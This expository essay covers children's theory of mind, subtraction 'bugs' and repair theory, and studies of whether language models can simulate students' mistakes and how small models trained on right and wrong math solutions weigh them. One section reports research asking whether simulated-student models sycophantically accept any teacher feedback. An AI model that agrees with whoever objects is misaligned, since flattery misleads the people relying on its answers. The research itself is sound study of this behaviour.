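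A perfect scale would make a child's results much easier to predict. Five tasks that a child can pass or fail allow 32 combinations of results, which take 5 bits to encode if all are equally likely. On a perfect scale, nobody passes a task without passing all the easier ones, so only six combinations are possible, and these take at most 2.6 bits.

But five unrelated skills would also produce an order of difficulty, just as more people can swim than can juggle. In an invented example, 95%, 85%, 70%, 50% and 20% of children of the same age pass the five tasks, and their results on the tasks are independent. About 62% of the children will still fit the scale perfectly. Knowing only the pass rates reduces the average number of bits needed to record a child's results from 5 to 3.5. A perfect scale with the same pass rates would reduce it to 2.4, so only the last 1.1 bits of the reduction would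 be evidence that the tasks are related.

Even those bits would not show that a theory connects the tasks. Older children are better at most things, so any five tasks of increasing difficulty will form something like a scale in a group of mixed ages. The common order is good evidence that children don't pick up facts about minds haphazardly, but much weaker evidence about whether a child who understands false belief uses that understanding when thinking about emotions or sarcasm.

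### Tests that barely correlate

In *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, Warnell and Redcay (2019) gave a varied set of theory-of-mind tasks to preschoolers, school-aged children and adults. In all three groups, people who did well on one task were hardly more likely to do well on another. Osterhaus and colleagues note that among the 4- and 6-year-olds, a combined score for false-belief tasks was not significantly associated with understanding hidden emotions or with two common tests of more advanced skills.

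Larger collections of results for older children and adults agree. In the Strange Stories test, people explain why a character said something that was not literally true, such as a joke or a lie. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, they choose the word that best describes the expression in a photograph of someone's eyes. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* reports an average correlation of 0.089 between the two across 27 samples of autistic and non-autistic people. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, knowing one of them saves

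−½ log2(1 − 0.089²) ≈ 0.006 bits

in encoding the other. Some of the correlations that researchers do find may have little to do with minds. According to Navarro (2022), in *What is theory of mind?*, recent research suggests that such tasks may reflect general cognitive ability instead.

Defenders of a single theory of mind can reply that the tests differ in too many other ways. In some, people read a story and put an explanation into words, while in others they interpret a photograph. Unreliable tests also make correlations look smaller than they are, but unreliability can't explain most of the gap. Even if half of the variation in each test's scores were noise, a measured correlation of 0.089 would correspond to a true one of only about 0.18.

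A better reply is that correlations between people measure how they differ, so they cannot detect a theory that everyone holds. Nearly all adults know that people can be mistaken. Their scores may differ because of vocabulary, attention or practice with faces, which vary independently. Likewise, the astronomers who disagreed about where people live on the earth had the same theory but understood the question differently. The absence of a cluster here does not prove that adults lack a theory, just as a cluster of related answers did not prove that any physics student had one.

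This reply does not work for preschoolers, because some of them understand false belief and others do not. If that understanding belonged to a theory that connects beliefs with emotions and speech, the children who had it should also do better on the other tasks. Warnell and Redcay's results for preschoolers are therefore stronger evidence against a unified theory than their results for adults.

### Simulation and modules

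Some psychologists think that people can predict one another without a theory. On the simulation account, a child imagines being in Maxi's place and notices what she would do there. She uses her own mind as the model, so she needs no principles about how beliefs cause actions. (The simulations of falling towers do need a model of physical objects.) If people understand others through themselves, they should understand their own false beliefs first. The similar success rates on questions about one's own and others' false beliefs count against this prediction. Harris, who defends simulation, replied that the task about oneself also tests memory, because it is hard to remember an earlier belief once one knows better.

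Alan Leslie proposes that a specialised module for representing beliefs and desires begins to work very early in life. In his account, a separate process selects which belief to attribute to someone, and young children fail because this process is still weak. Wang and Leslie (2016), in *Is Implicit Theory of Mind the ‘Real Deal’?*, add that people start by assuming that others share their beliefs, which is usually a good guess because most everyday beliefs are true. They found signs of this assumption in where preschoolers and adults looked while waiting for someone to act. But in three experiments by other researchers, young adults showed no bias towards their own knowledge when reporting what someone else believed.

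Wellman and colleagues argued that if hard tasks were hiding an early ability, easier tasks should help the youngest children most and bring them above chance. Several changes to the task did help. At 44 months, when children normally answered correctly half the time, success rose to 66% if someone moved the chocolate to trick Maxi, and to 68% if the chocolate was gone. But these changes helped children of all ages about equally, and even combined they did not bring children under 40 months reliably above chance.

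Scholl and Leslie (2001), in *Minds, Modules, and Meta‐Analysis*, replied that the meta-analysis was a useful summary but did not advance theory about the mechanisms. A selection process that matures slowly could indeed produce the same curve as a change of theory. In the meta-analysis, children aged two and a half to three were more than 85% correct in only two conditions, both from one study, and they could have succeeded there by repeating what a character had just said he thought. Later experiments strengthened the case for early ability. Two-and-a-half-year-olds answered above chance when the task demanded little self-control and they had first had two practice trials at answering questions. They failed when the practice was less effective or the task demanded more self-control.

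Self-control also matters at later ages. In *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, Devine and Hughes combined 102 studies of 9,994 children aged 3 to 6. They found a moderate association between false-belief understanding and executive function, the group of skills that includes planning and holding back a tempting answer. All sides can accept this finding, but they interpret it differently. To Leslie, it suggests that children know about false beliefs but cannot yet use that knowledge. A theory theorist may say that children must be able to ignore the real chocolate before they can learn about beliefs.

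Researchers who record where infants look, instead of asking them questions, have reported that infants in their second year expect people to act on false beliefs. If so, the concept appears before the change at around four. But other laboratories have failed to reproduce several of these results. An effect that had seemed to show that adults automatically track other people's beliefs also turned out to depend on the timing of an attention check, regardless of what the other person believed.

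Kaltefleiter, Schuwerk and Kloo (2024) followed 75 children and found that success on an undemanding false-belief task at 33 months was related to success at 52 months on a task about the unexpected contents of a container, even after allowing for language and executive function. Early success was not related to success on a task like Maxi's. The first result supports the idea that an ability continues from toddlerhood, but the second is hard for both sides to explain. The two kinds of task were equally difficult on average in the meta-analysis, but that evidently does not mean that success on each has the same origins.

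A mixture of the accounts is also possible. *A Bayesian Framework for False Belief Reasoning in Children* combines theory and simulation in one model, so a child could start from her own view and correct it with what she knows about other people.

### Short rules for children and separate rates for adults

A short rule predicts the youngest children's answers, whichever account is right. "People look for a thing where it is" takes one clause, or 50 bits at the earlier rate. The true rule takes two clauses, or 100 bits, because it says that people look where they believe a thing is and that they believe it is where they last saw it. The compression advantage of truth is therefore −50 bits. A difference this small could disappear in another description language, but the comparison shows how the error can be an incomplete version of the truth. The short rule gives correct predictions whenever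 people's beliefs are true. If a predictor without the extra clause had to guess between two places whenever someone was mistaken, each guess would take one bit. The extra clause would therefore make up for its 50 bits after 50 such cases, and fiction alone contains far more than that.

The short rule doesn't apply when the chocolate is gone, because the youngest children then guess. A predictor needs a trigger of perhaps 20 bits to restrict the rule to cases where the object is still there, and a full bit for each answer in the other cases. If it also stores the rule about people who can't see an object, it needs a selector of up to log2 3 ≈ 1.6 bits per child to specify which of the table's three rules the child is using, and less if the child's age is given.

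One extra clause explains little about adults' errors, because adults have the true account and their errors depend on the test. Knowing a preschooler's answer to one false-belief story saves about 0.37 bits on the next, if half the group passes and answers agree 84% of the time. That is about sixty times the saving from one adult test to another, although the comparison exaggerates the difference because the children's two stories were much more alike. A predictor of adults would need a separate error rate for each kind of task, plus any available information about the person's vocabulary, attention and general ability. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, complain that research has concentrated on which concepts people have and neglected how well they use them. Most of the remaining bits needed to predict adults' answers concern how well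 they use the concepts.

According to diSessa and his colleagues, there may be no neutral way to say whether naive psychology or naive physics is more fragmented, because nobody can count situations neutrally. To an adult, Maxi's chocolate and the crayon box pose the same problem. A researcher who counts them as one situation will find children less consistent than a researcher who counts them as two, and the children may not divide them up as either researcher does. The same problem affects comparisons with physics. Children under 44 months gave matching answers to two similar false-belief stories 81% of the time, and diSessa's older American children repeated their answer to an identical question about a stone equally often. Naive psychology might seem more coherent because the stories had different characters and objects, but that depends on whether those differences make them separate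 situations.

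## Subtraction errors as faulty procedures

Written subtraction is easier to divide into situations than questions about stones or hidden chocolate, because each column either needs borrowing or doesn't, and a teacher can list every step of the method. This let John Seely Brown and Richard Burton write pupils' errors as computer programs in the 1970s. They called a faulty version of a procedure a bug if it reproduced a pupil's wrong answers exactly. Other researchers call it a malrule.

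One bug is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column. For 542 − 389, a pupil with this bug takes 2 from 9, 4 from 8 and 3 from 5, and writes 247 instead of 153. The same pupil would write 333 for 705 − 432, which should be 273, but would get 768 − 425 right because no column needs borrowing.

Brown and Burton published their diagnostic program, BUGGY, in 1978. A year earlier, Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, described a boy whose teacher thought for much of the school year that he made random mistakes. Whenever a column of an addition came to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and left out the units digit, so 923 + 481 came to 114. In a word problem about a family who had driven 2,975 miles of a tour and had 1,828 to go, he gave the total length as 3,191 miles instead of 4,803, and his teacher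 concluded that he had trouble with word problems too. He made the same error in multiplication. A predictor could have stored one faulty step and used it for addition, word problems and multiplication.

By 1980 researchers had used BUGGY and its successor, DEBUGGY, on several thousand pupils' tests and were finding few new bugs, according to Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*. A year later Friend and Burton listed 110 basic subtraction bugs, which can combine into many more. But the programs left many pupils unexplained. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, put the share of children whom such programs could not diagnose at about 50%. (This is a different Burton.)

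### From a missing rule to a wrong answer

Brown and VanLehn wanted to know why pupils have these bugs and not others. They wrote the standard American method of subtraction as twelve short rules, one of which is to borrow when the top digit is too small. Suppose a pupil lacks this rule, because he has forgotten it or his class hasn't reached it yet. In 82 − 25 he treats the units like any other column and tries to take 5 from 2, which he knows he can't do. Brown and VanLehn call this an impasse. A computer program would stop here, but a pupil usually improvises a way to continue, which Brown and VanLehn call a repair.

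The repairs are general tricks that could be used in many tasks. The pupil can skip the step, give up on the sum, or swap the two digits and take 2 from 5 instead of 5 from 2. He can also go back to counting and answer zero, reasoning that someone who has two apples and loses five has none left. If he swaps the digits, an observer will see the bug of always taking the smaller digit from the larger.

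The table shows what these four repairs produce when one of three rules is missing. The problems are 82 − 25 and 305 − 107, whose correct answers are 57 and 198. A square marks a column that the pupil leaves blank.

| Repair | No rule for when to borrow | No rule for adding ten | No rule for borrowing from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the step | 6□ and 20□ | 5□ and 19□ | 57 and 20□ |
| Give up | no answers | no answers | 57 and no answer |
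| Swap the digits | 63 and 202 | 53 and 192 | 57 and 202 |
| Count, and write zero | 60 and 200 | 50 and 190 | 57 and 200 |

The last column requires two repairs. The pupil tries to take one from the zero, gets stuck, and returns to the units without borrowing. There he gets stuck again and uses one of the four repairs. Brown and VanLehn found no bug that needed more than three repairs.

Two other missing rules produce bugs without an impasse. For example, a pupil may write a 9 over a zero but not reduce the next digit, and so get 179 instead of 79 for 207 − 128. The pupil can carry out every step of this procedure, so there is nothing to repair.

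### What repair theory predicted and missed

The twelve combinations in the table amount to eleven different procedures, because giving up looks the same in the first two columns. Brown and VanLehn also assume that pupils reject some repairs because the result looks wrong, and they call each such test a critic. One critic rejects answers with gaps. It removes the whole top row, which contains one procedure that experts considered absurd, one that nobody had observed and one that pupils do follow. Pupils had produced all eight remaining procedures, so in this sample the theory predicts eight real bugs, misses one and makes no false predictions.

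Repair theory did less well with a bug called Stutter-Subtract. In 7654 − 31, a pupil with this bug runs out of digits in the bottom row and keeps subtracting the 3, getting 4323. To explain this, Brown and VanLehn needed a repair in which the pupil looks to the right for a usable digit. But the same repair predicts that a pupil who can't borrow from a zero will borrow from the column that needed the extra ten. Nobody had observed this error, and Brown and VanLehn thought it implausible. They kept the repair and relied on critics to remove the false prediction.

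They also had to restrict which rules could be missing. If a pupil lacked only the rule for ordinary borrowing, he would be able to borrow from a zero but not from a seven. They ruled this out, arguing that pupils learn the ordinary case first and so can't lose it while keeping the special case.

Brown and VanLehn tested whether a stock of general ideas would also explain errors that nobody makes, a question that diSessa's account of the tossed coin left open. However, they chose the twelve rules and the repairs by comparing different versions with the bugs they had already collected, so the eight successes are partly a result of fitting. They admitted that the account of missing rules had faults. They used deletion as a convenient way to describe incomplete knowledge, and did not claim that pupils once knew the whole method and then lost part of it. In *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill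 Acquisition*, VanLehn (1983) later proposed a theory of how pupils learn such procedures.

### A list and a generator as two codes

Brown and VanLehn described the original catalogue as an "extensional, ad hoc theory", since it explains a pupil's errors by finding them on a list. Repair theory generates the list instead. Both are codes for the same errors, so we can compare their lengths.

At 50 bits per bug, the rate used earlier for elements, listing the eight bugs takes 400 bits. The generator needs the four repairs in the table, a fifth for going back to the units when borrowing fails, and a critic. At 30 bits each, these six parts take 180 bits. Specifying the three rules that may be missing adds log2 12 = 3.6 bits per rule, which brings the total to about 191 bits. This comparison assumes that the predictor already stores the correct method. If a fourth missing rule produced three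 new bugs, it would add 3.6 bits to the generator and 150 to the list.

The generator can also waste bits by giving probability to bugs that no pupil has, which leaves less for the others. If there are eleven equally likely bugs, specifying one takes 3.46 bits. The critic reduces this to 3 bits, saving 0.46 bits per pupil. But when a pupil does have the bug that the critic removes, the predictor has to encode the blanks one at a time. On a test with 20 columns that need borrowing, this takes up to 66 bits, at 3.3 bits for each choice among nine wrong digits and a blank. So the critic shortens the message only if fewer than about one pupil in 145 has that bug. A psychologist has good reason to reject a theory that predicts absurd errors, but missing an error that pupils do make may be worse for a predictor.

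Encoded on its own, the most famous bug is also shorter than correct subtraction. A pupil who never borrows doesn't need the six rules about how to borrow or the one about when to borrow. That leaves five rules, and the swap adds a sixth. At 30 bits per rule, the bug takes 180 bits and correct subtraction takes 360, so the compression advantage of truth is −180 bits. But pupils and textbooks also produce many correct answers, so a predictor will normally store the correct method. It can then describe the bug in only 5.6 more bits, 3.6 for the missing rule and 2 for the repair.

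### Slips and switches

Some of the children whom the programs could not diagnose may have had a bug and also made slips. Brown and VanLehn distinguish bugs, which reflect a mistaken belief about the method, from slips, which are unintended, such as misremembering 9 − 4. If pupils with a firm bug slip on 3% of answers, only 54% of their 20-question tests will be free of slips, so a diagnosis that required a perfect match would fail for nearly half of them.

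Other pupils may switch between bugs. A pupil who lacks the rule for when to borrow might swap the digits on Monday and write zeros on Wednesday, because the missing rule causes the impasse but does not determine the repair. VanLehn's *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* refers to a 1982 empirical study that followed up repair theory. In his work from this period, VanLehn called such switches between bugs "bug migrations".

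Switching lengthens the selector, but much less for the generator than for the list. Suppose a pupil who lacks one rule chooses at random among the four repairs in each of 20 sums. The generator specifies the missing rule once and uses 2 bits per sum to specify the repair, about 44 bits in total. A predictor with a list of 110 equally likely bugs would need 6.8 bits per sum, or 136 in total, unless it could learn which bugs tend to occur together. If the pupil always used the same repair, the generator would need only 5.6 bits in total.

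Repair theory therefore combines features of both views of naive knowledge. Like a theory, the incomplete method is explicit and can stay the same for weeks. The repairs are a stock of general tricks, and particular situations trigger them, as they do diSessa's elements.

### Malrules as tests for language models

Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026), in *MalruleLib*, extended Brown and Burton's approach to much of school mathematics. They took 101 malrules from 67 publications and wrote each as a program, along with 498 question templates. For any question, the programs produce a correct solution and a faulty one, step by step. In one malrule, the pupil borrows without reducing the next digit, so 561 − 526 comes to 45 instead of 35. In another, the pupil replaces √(a² + b²) with a + b, and concludes that someone who walks 8 blocks east and 3 north is 11 blocks from the start in a straight line, instead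 of about 8.5.

Chen and colleagues showed language models one mistake by an imaginary student and asked them to predict the same student's answer to another question. The second question came either from the same template or from a different one, such as a word problem instead of a formula. Some tests also included the student's working, and others gave only a description of the malrule in words. The nine models, with between 4 and 120 billion parameters, were much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

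| Task | Average of nine models | gpt-oss-120b | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the question correctly | 65.7% | 65.0% | 70.4% |
| Apply a malrule described in words | 32.3% | 48.8% | 39.6% |
| Infer it from an answer, same template | 56.1% | 77.1% | 47.7% |
| Infer it from an answer, new template | 40.5% | 56.9% | 34.6% |
| Infer it from the working, new template | 46.5% | 60.9% | 48.5% |

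The gap between the first row and the others shows that a model can be competent at the mathematics without being able to predict a particular mistake. But part of the gap may come from the task, because one wrong answer can fit several malrules. In the earlier table, a pupil who never borrows and one who can't borrow from zero both answer 202 to 305 − 107, though they would answer 82 − 25 differently. A predictor given only the 202 would have to guess which malrule produced it. This ambiguity would matter more when the template changes, since two malrules that give the same answer to one kind of question may give different answers to another.

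Models score low on malrules described in words, and ambiguous evidence can't explain those scores. Chen and colleagues suggest that models have trouble turning a phrase such as "distribute the square root" into exact steps, and that training encourages models to correct mistakes rather than imitate them.

The imaginary students are also far more regular than real ones. They never make slips or switch between malrules, and the programs choose numbers so that the malrule always applies. The benchmark therefore leaves out the selector and the triggers, which took up most of the bits in the studies of force.

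The scores give only a rough lower limit on the number of bits needed to encode a student's answer. Chen and colleagues let gpt-oss-120b draw its answers according to its own probabilities, so its 56.9% success rate approximates the average probability it gave to the student's answer. The average number of bits per answer therefore can't be lower than about −log2 0.569 = 0.81. It could be much higher, because a few answers with probabilities near zero would take very many bits. Even an exact figure would include only the bits needed to use the malrule after one example, not those needed to store it.

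### Learning to imitate mistakes

Chen and colleagues started from malrules that researchers had already described. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make Mistakes*, tried to have a language model find misconceptions by itself. Their method, MISTAKE, has four steps:

1. The model proposes three wrong answers to a question.
2. For each wrong answer, it describes a misconception that could have led to it.
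3. It then answers the question as a student with that misconception would.
4. If this leads back to the same wrong answer, the example gets more weight in training.

For instance, a student asked for the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10 answers 17 instead of 27. The model might generate the explanation that the student thinks the range is the largest number, which reproduces the answer 17. A vaguer explanation, that the student doesn't subtract the smallest number from the largest, could lead to many answers, so it would usually fail the check. The check resembles a test of whether a receiver could recover the answer from a coded message. But it doesn't penalize length, so a misconception that applies to a single question could pass as easily as a general one.

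Ross and Andreas used MISTAKE to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in four rounds. They tested it on questions from the Eedi collection, in which teachers had written the wrong options and labelled the misconceptions behind many of them. After training, the model chose the option that fitted a given misconception 44.4% of the time, up from 40.8%. Ruling out the correct option and then guessing would give 33%. OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1 reached 66.3% without this training, although it solved 92.4% of the questions correctly. MISTAKE improved Llama more at inventing wrong answers, raising the share of its suggestions that matched a teacher's wrong option from 22.6% to 37.1%.

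The Eedi labels also show how long a list of misconceptions can become. The collection's 1,857 questions have 4,338 labelled options, which refer to 2,587 different misconceptions, an average of about 1.7 options per misconception. If each misconception took 50 bits to describe, the list would take far more bits than it saved on these questions, because specifying one of three wrong options takes only 1.585 bits. The list could save more bits than it takes on a much larger set of questions if each misconception explained many answers there. A generator like repair theory might shorten the list, but the labels alone don't show whether one exists.

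### Several routes to one mistake

Two pupils can also reach the same wrong answer by different routes. Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, generated several lines of reasoning for each wrong answer and kept those that were realistic, different from one another and consistent with the answer. To test consistency, they hid the final answer and asked a model to continue the student's reasoning without correcting it.

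The models often corrected the student's mistake anyway. Without examples, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached the student's wrong answer in 21.6% of cases and the correct answer in 70.4%. With five worked examples, it still reached the student's wrong answer in only 25.7% of cases. The smaller gpt-oss-20b did so in 61.7% of cases with examples. Ikram and colleagues then trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 2,220 examples of the task, and it reached the student's wrong answer in 70.2% of cases and the correct one in only 4.6%. Its training examples came from the same collection of dialogues as the test, which gave it an advantage. An older language model playing students produced the mistakes in that collection, so they may differ from children's mistakes.

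Some generated reasoning reached the student's wrong answer without explaining the error. In one problem, the correct answer was 10 plastic spoons per package, but the student answered 4. Claude Sonnet 4 worked out the 10 and then subtracted 6 for no good reason. Ikram and colleagues rejected such cases because a student who could solve the equation would have no reason to then subtract 6.

An answer can take fewer bits to encode when a student could reach it by more than one route. If a predictor gives each of two routes a probability of 1/8, the answer they share has a probability of 1/4 and takes 2 bits to encode instead of 3. But that answer doesn't show which route the student took, so the next one may take extra bits to encode if the two routes lead to different answers.

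### Simulated students who accept every correction

If a pupil has a real misconception, a teacher's explanation should help more when it addresses that misconception than when it addresses another one. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested whether language models playing students behave this way. They gave each model a question and a wrong answer it had supposedly given, but did not tell it which misconception caused the answer. The model then got one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addressed that misconception, misaligned feedback addressed a different one from the same area of mathematics, and generic feedback indicated only that the answer was wrong.

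The researchers measured how often the model changed to the correct answer in each case and calculated a score,

F_T − ½(F_M + F_G),

where F_T, F_M and F_G are the rates after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. A student who responded only to the right explanation would score 1, and one who responded to all feedback equally would score 0.

All seven models scored close to zero. On questions from MalruleLib, gpt-oss-120b changed to the correct answer 96% of the time after targeted feedback, 94% after misaligned feedback and 93% after generic feedback, for a score of 0.02. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was somewhat more selective, with rates of 73%, 68% and 59% and a score of 0.09. Asking the models to consider whether the feedback was relevant made little difference. In another version, the models first explained the wrong answer, and several gave explanations that fitted the misconception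 well but abandoned them as soon as the teacher objected.

Such a model may be unable to maintain the misconception, or its training may have made it likely to agree and to give correct answers. Do and colleagues found that the models seldom just agreed with the teacher. They usually worked through the question again, and the models best able to solve it without help were the least selective. This suggests that the models were solving the problem again more than simply flattering the teacher. But training could also explain why they did so, because a model trained to be helpful may treat any objection as a request for the right answer. And because nobody told the models which misconception they were supposed to have, they may never have adopted one.

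Further training made the models more selective, so their original behaviour was not a fixed limit. Do and colleagues trained two of them on synthetic responses in which a student accepted targeted feedback but resisted other kinds. On MalruleLib, the score rose by 0.555 for Qwen3-4B and by 0.447 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but on the Eedi questions the gains were only 0.25 and 0.09. The experiment had no human pupils for comparison, however, and a real child told only that an answer is wrong may also notice the mistake and correct it.

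The number of bits needed to encode the misconception depends on the probability the model gives to the pupil's wrong answer before the teacher speaks, which none of these rates measures. A model could predict that answer almost perfectly and still change it at the first objection, while another could keep giving a wrong answer despite objections without having any rule that predicts the pupil's next error.

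## Language models trained on right and wrong answers

A language model may correct a student's mistake because the truth takes fewer bits to encode, or merely because its training text contained more right answers than wrong ones. These explanations are hard to separate for a commercial model because nobody has counted the errors in its training text. Krestnikov avoided this problem by training small language models from scratch on mathematics he generated himself, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. He also varied how the wrong solutions arose. In the first version of his preprint, from March 2026, he claimed that models favor whichever answers compress best. In the latest version, he uses a stricter measure and withdraws much of that claim.

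### Problems with two solutions

The main corpus contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factorization, equation solving and differentiation. Each appears once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and the correct answer is 2x + 15. In the random version of the corpus, a program replaces a step with a plausible miscalculation, so the answer might be 2x + 11. In the coherent version, all wrong solutions to the same type of problem follow one false rule. For brackets, the rule is to multiply only the first term, so a(b + c) becomes ab + c and the answer is 2x + 5.

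The two solutions are equally common and have the same format, and nothing indicates who wrote them. The models follow the design of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and have 3.5, 12, 26 or 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Krestnikov later added models that use a newer design, Qwen3, and have 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters.

He predicted from the two-part code that models would prefer correct solutions over random errors, which share no rule, but would not prefer them over errors that follow a single false rule.

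### How copying frequencies can look like a preference

The first version mainly reported pair accuracy, the percentage of problems for which a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one wrong solution. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, pair accuracy rose from 65% in the smallest models to 85% in those with 86 million parameters. When they followed the coherent rules, it stayed between 44% and 51%. These results seemed to strongly support the predictions.

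Pair accuracy favours the right answer whenever the wrong answers take several forms, even if the model only copies frequencies from its training data. If half the answers to a question are right and the rest are split equally among five wrong forms, such a model assigns a probability of 50% to the right answer and 10% to each wrong form.

Comparing the two probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because it gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%, while the probability share, which counts all five wrong forms, is 50%. In the latest version, Krestnikov lists every wrong answer his program could have generated for a problem and calculates the share from the whole list.

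### Random errors and coherent rules

The table gives both measures for random errors in the main corpus. It also gives shares from a second corpus, which contains equal numbers of right and wrong solutions but does not pair one of each for every problem. A share of 50% means no preference.

| Parameters | Pair accuracy, random errors | Share, random errors | Share, random errors, second corpus | Share, coherent rules, second corpus |
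|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

On the main corpus, only the largest of these models preferred the correct solutions to random errors. On the second corpus, models with 12 million parameters or more did. A model that has not learned the mathematics spreads its probability over wrong answers even if it has never seen one, so the smaller models' low shares do not mean that they preferred errors. Krestnikov checked this with models trained on error-free text, which should have had a share of 100%. The share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. The low shares could therefore hide a small preference for the truth in the smaller models.

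The shares were between 43.5% and 48.8% against the coherent rules of the main corpus. In the first version, Krestnikov interpreted similar values below 50% as evidence that models actively prefer a false system when it is simpler. He now attributes them to answer length. The models predict one character at a time, and each extra character lowers the probability of the whole solution, so the false solutions had an advantage because they were on average 0.58 characters shorter. When he compared only solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3% on the main corpus and between 49.3% and 49.9% on the second. This explanation fits most of the shortfall, but up to about three points remain unexplained on the main corpus.

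The 59.0% may overstate the preference for the truth, because the share leaves out wrong answers that are not on Krestnikov's list. A model trained on many random errors may also give some probability to errors that his program could never produce. If it gives the correct answer 50%, the listed errors 35% and unlisted errors 15%, its share is 0.5 / 0.85 = 59%, even though right and wrong answers are equally likely overall. Unlisted errors should matter little with a single false rule, because the model can learn the one wrong answer exactly. They could therefore explain some or all of the difference between the random and coherent versions. Krestnikov acknowledges that the share depends on the listed answers, and that his check with error-free text doesn't exclude a bias in models trained on contradictions.

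A further experiment allows a rough test of this possibility. Krestnikov trained models of 86 million parameters on corpora with one, two or four random errors for every correct solution. If a model copied these frequencies, the correct solution would have 50%, 33% and 20% of the probability given to the listed answers. On solutions of equal length, its actual share was 57.3%, 40.9% and 31.4%. Moving a quarter of the errors' probability to unlisted answers would raise the predicted shares to 57%, 40% and 25%. This fits the first two results well but not the third, which would require moving about 45%. Either the models gave more probability to unlisted errors after training on more kinds of error, or they had some bias towards correct answers.

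An ideal predictor of this text would have a share of 50% in every version of the corpus. A constant share of 59% uses about 0.024 more bits per answer, so the preference for the truth, if real, would have to come from the limits of the model or its training rather than from good compression.

Krestnikov also had the models write solutions, always choosing the most likely next character. At every size, models trained with random errors solved more problems than those trained with coherent errors. The rates were 31.1% versus 20.8% at 3.5 million parameters and 52.8% versus 35.5% at 86 million. These figures don't depend on a list of wrong answers, but here too, scattered errors can make the correct solution the most likely one.

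### Why the length claim failed

Krestnikov's first version also claimed that models reject a false system more strongly if it takes more bits to describe. He supported this with one experiment and later added another, but neither result held under the new measure.

The original experiment used models with 3.5 million parameters. It had several false rules for each type of problem and picked one at random to produce each wrong solution. All the rules were short, but predicting a wrong solution would also require specifying which rule applied.

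| Number of false rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy | 46.6% | 77.6% | 82.8% | 84.8% | 88.3% |
| Probability share | 47.9% | 47.8% | 41.8% | 41.9% | 38.7% |

Adding a second rule raised pair accuracy by 31 points but left the share almost unchanged. The increase came from dividing the same probability between two wrong answers. The share then fell as Krestnikov added more rules, but the decline is not good evidence that the models preferred errors, because models this small have low shares even after training on error-free text.

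In the other experiment, Krestnikov used a single false rule and made it longer by giving it 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored constants. The results for 86 million parameters, the size at which the measure is most reliable, were:

| Constants in the false rule | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share against the one wrong answer in the corpus | 55.6% | 60.7% | 67.2% | 71.8% |
| Share against all possible wrong answers | 55.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% | 51.3% |

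Counted together, the wrong answers were no less successful when the rule was longer. The first row seems to show a decline because the models had not fully learned which constant belonged to which problem, so they spread their probability over several candidates and gave each one less.

A correlation from the first version failed for the same reason. Krestnikov had compressed the right and wrong solutions with gzip, a file-compression program, and found that pair accuracy tended to be higher when the wrong solutions compressed less well. But adding false rules makes the wrong solutions more varied, which both lengthens the compressed file and raises pair accuracy.

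The result agrees with the earlier argument that an ideal predictor reproduces the human mixture of answers, however long the theories behind them are.

The version with one constant is also an exception to the finding about coherent rules. It is a single consistent false rule, so the share should have been about 50%, but it was 62.6%, 63.0%, 57.5% and 55.6% from the smallest models to the largest. The answers differed in length by less than a twentieth of a character, so length can't be the cause. Krestnikov leaves open which property of a rule makes the difference. His finding that models do not filter out coherent errors therefore applies to the other rules he tried, but may not apply to every short rule.

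### Errors with a learnable trigger

Krestnikov next kept the possible errors the same and varied how easily a model could predict which one would occur. In the multiplication problems, the wrong answer is the correct product plus a number from a table of ten. The last digit of one factor determines which number to add. For example, if the table says to add 7 whenever that digit is 3, 23 × 14 gives 329 instead of 322. A model can at least partly learn this connection.

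In other corpora, the choice depends on the sum of two or three last digits, which is harder to learn, or on the sum of all the numbers in the problem, which the models never learned. In the random corpus, chance decides. Krestnikov tested the models on problems that were not in their training text, and calculated each share from the same list of about 17 or 18 wrong answers per problem. The results for 474 million parameters were:

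| What determines the wrong answer | Share against all listed errors | Share against the one error that the rule produces |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9% | none |
| All the numbers in the problem | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Three digits | 48.8% | 91.6% |
| Two digits | 49.2% | 88.6% |
| One digit | 43.4% | 65.1% |

The last column shows how well the models learned the selector. The value would be 50% for a model that had learned it perfectly and otherwise copied frequencies, and about 91% for a model that spread the wrong answers' probability evenly over the ten table entries. The models learned a good deal about the selector when it had one digit, but almost nothing when it had three.

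The correct answer did worst when the trigger was easiest to learn. Krestnikov concludes that the correct answer's share depends on how predictable the errors are, not on how long their description is. He found the same order in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters. At 3.08 billion, the correct answer's share was 56.6% against random errors, 49.3% against a single coherent rule and 43.7% against errors that depended on one digit.

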